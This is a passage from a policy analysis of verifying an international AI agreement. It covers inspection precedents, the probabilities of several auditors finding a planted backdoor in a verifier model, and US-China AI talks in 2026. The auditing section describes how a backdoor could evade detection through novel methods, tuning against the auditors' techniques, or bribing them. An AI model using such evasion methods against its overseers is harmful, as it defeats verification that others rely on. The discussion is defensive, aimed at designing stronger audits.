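Rival states have rarely let outsiders inspect for them. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 inspection arrangements from Uppsala University's database, which is also the source of the verification scores discussed earlier. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements from agreements between two states. In agreements among more than two states, the parties inspected each other in 53% of arrangements, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26%, and an existing outside body inspected in 21%.

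The proposals for AI show a similar preference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort.

The figures suggest that A and B would want to do their own inspecting, but they don't show that B could do it well. A treaty can contain several arrangements, so the 61 don't represent 61 separate decisions to exclude outsiders. Washington and Moscow probably made many of the arrangements, and both had plenty of missile experts. Like the verification scores, the data leave out each side's skill at checking equipment, so they can't show what a state does when its own inspectors aren't good enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was between very unequal parties, relied on the IAEA.

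Outside institutions have had a larger role when one state suspects another of a violation. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations) in the data, although they accounted for only 21% of all arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an institution's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They also warn that states have avoided requesting a formal challenge inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful patron, so they propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. A weaker state could ask for something similar with a shared verifier, such as a new outside audit every year, so that it would never have to accuse A to get one.

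### What several auditors add

B could also hire several auditors, none of them good enough alone. If each finds a backdoor with probability 0.3 and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of three finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66.

Four auditors would reach 0.76, just short of the 0.77 that B needs in the example, and five would reach 0.83.

But auditors are unlikely to be fully independent. Many use the same free software, learned from the same papers or once worked for the same companies. Suppose that half the time they all search the same way, so they all find the backdoor or all miss it, and the rest of the time they search independently. The table shows how much of the gain remains.

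| Number of auditors | Fully independent | Same search half the time | Always the same search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

In the middle column, the chance never rises above 0.65, however many auditors B hires. B could reach 0.77 only if its auditors searched in the same way less than about a third of the time. Hiring one team with a different method would then help more than hiring five more with the usual one.

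Even auditors who share nothing can fail together if the backdoor is unusually well hidden. Suppose each auditor finds 60% of ordinary backdoors and none that use a new method. If half of all backdoors use the new method, each auditor finds 30% of them on average, but three auditors together find only 47%. If A always uses the new method, they find none.

Several auditors also offer some protection against bribery, since a single honest one can expose a backdoor. If A controls each auditor with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, three auditors still have a 56% chance of finding the backdoor. But more auditors raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of clean models, three will together flag about 14%. B can reduce false alarms by rejecting a verifier only when an auditor supplies an input that makes it misbehave, but B would then have to ignore backdoors that leave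 only suspicious traces in the weights.

B could get more from its auditors by choosing them at random from a long list after A has handed over the final weights. A would then have less chance to test its backdoor against their particular methods or to bribe them. This requires many capable auditors, and at present there are few.

### AI institutes and embedded evaluators

Governments already test AI models together, mostly with friendly states. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States and nine other members launched in November 2024, has run several joint exercises. In the early ones, institutes ran the same tests on the same model and compared results, partly to learn how differences in method change the scores. In 2025 they tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. None of the published exercises seems to have involved searching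 for a planted backdoor.

These exercises resemble the early work of the Group of Scientific Experts, because institutes learn from them how far they can rely on each other's measurements. But that group included Soviet scientists, while the AI network has so far worked without China, whose trust would matter most for a shared verifier.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators within it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who were present throughout training would see much more than the finished weights. However, a company's promise gives a foreign government no say over who the evaluators are or what they may report. For B to benefit, A would have to accept evaluators that B had helped choose.

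### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, but they don't appear to have discussed a shared verifier. They held a first dialogue on AI in September during trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November 2026".

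On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help B's experts learn how A tests its models, but it would not by itself let either state check the other's models.

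Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

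It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, as there seems to be no public report that it did, or that verification was on its agenda. Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the exchange as due that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November.

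The incident channel may do more to bring the two countries' technical staff together. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in the same article that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.
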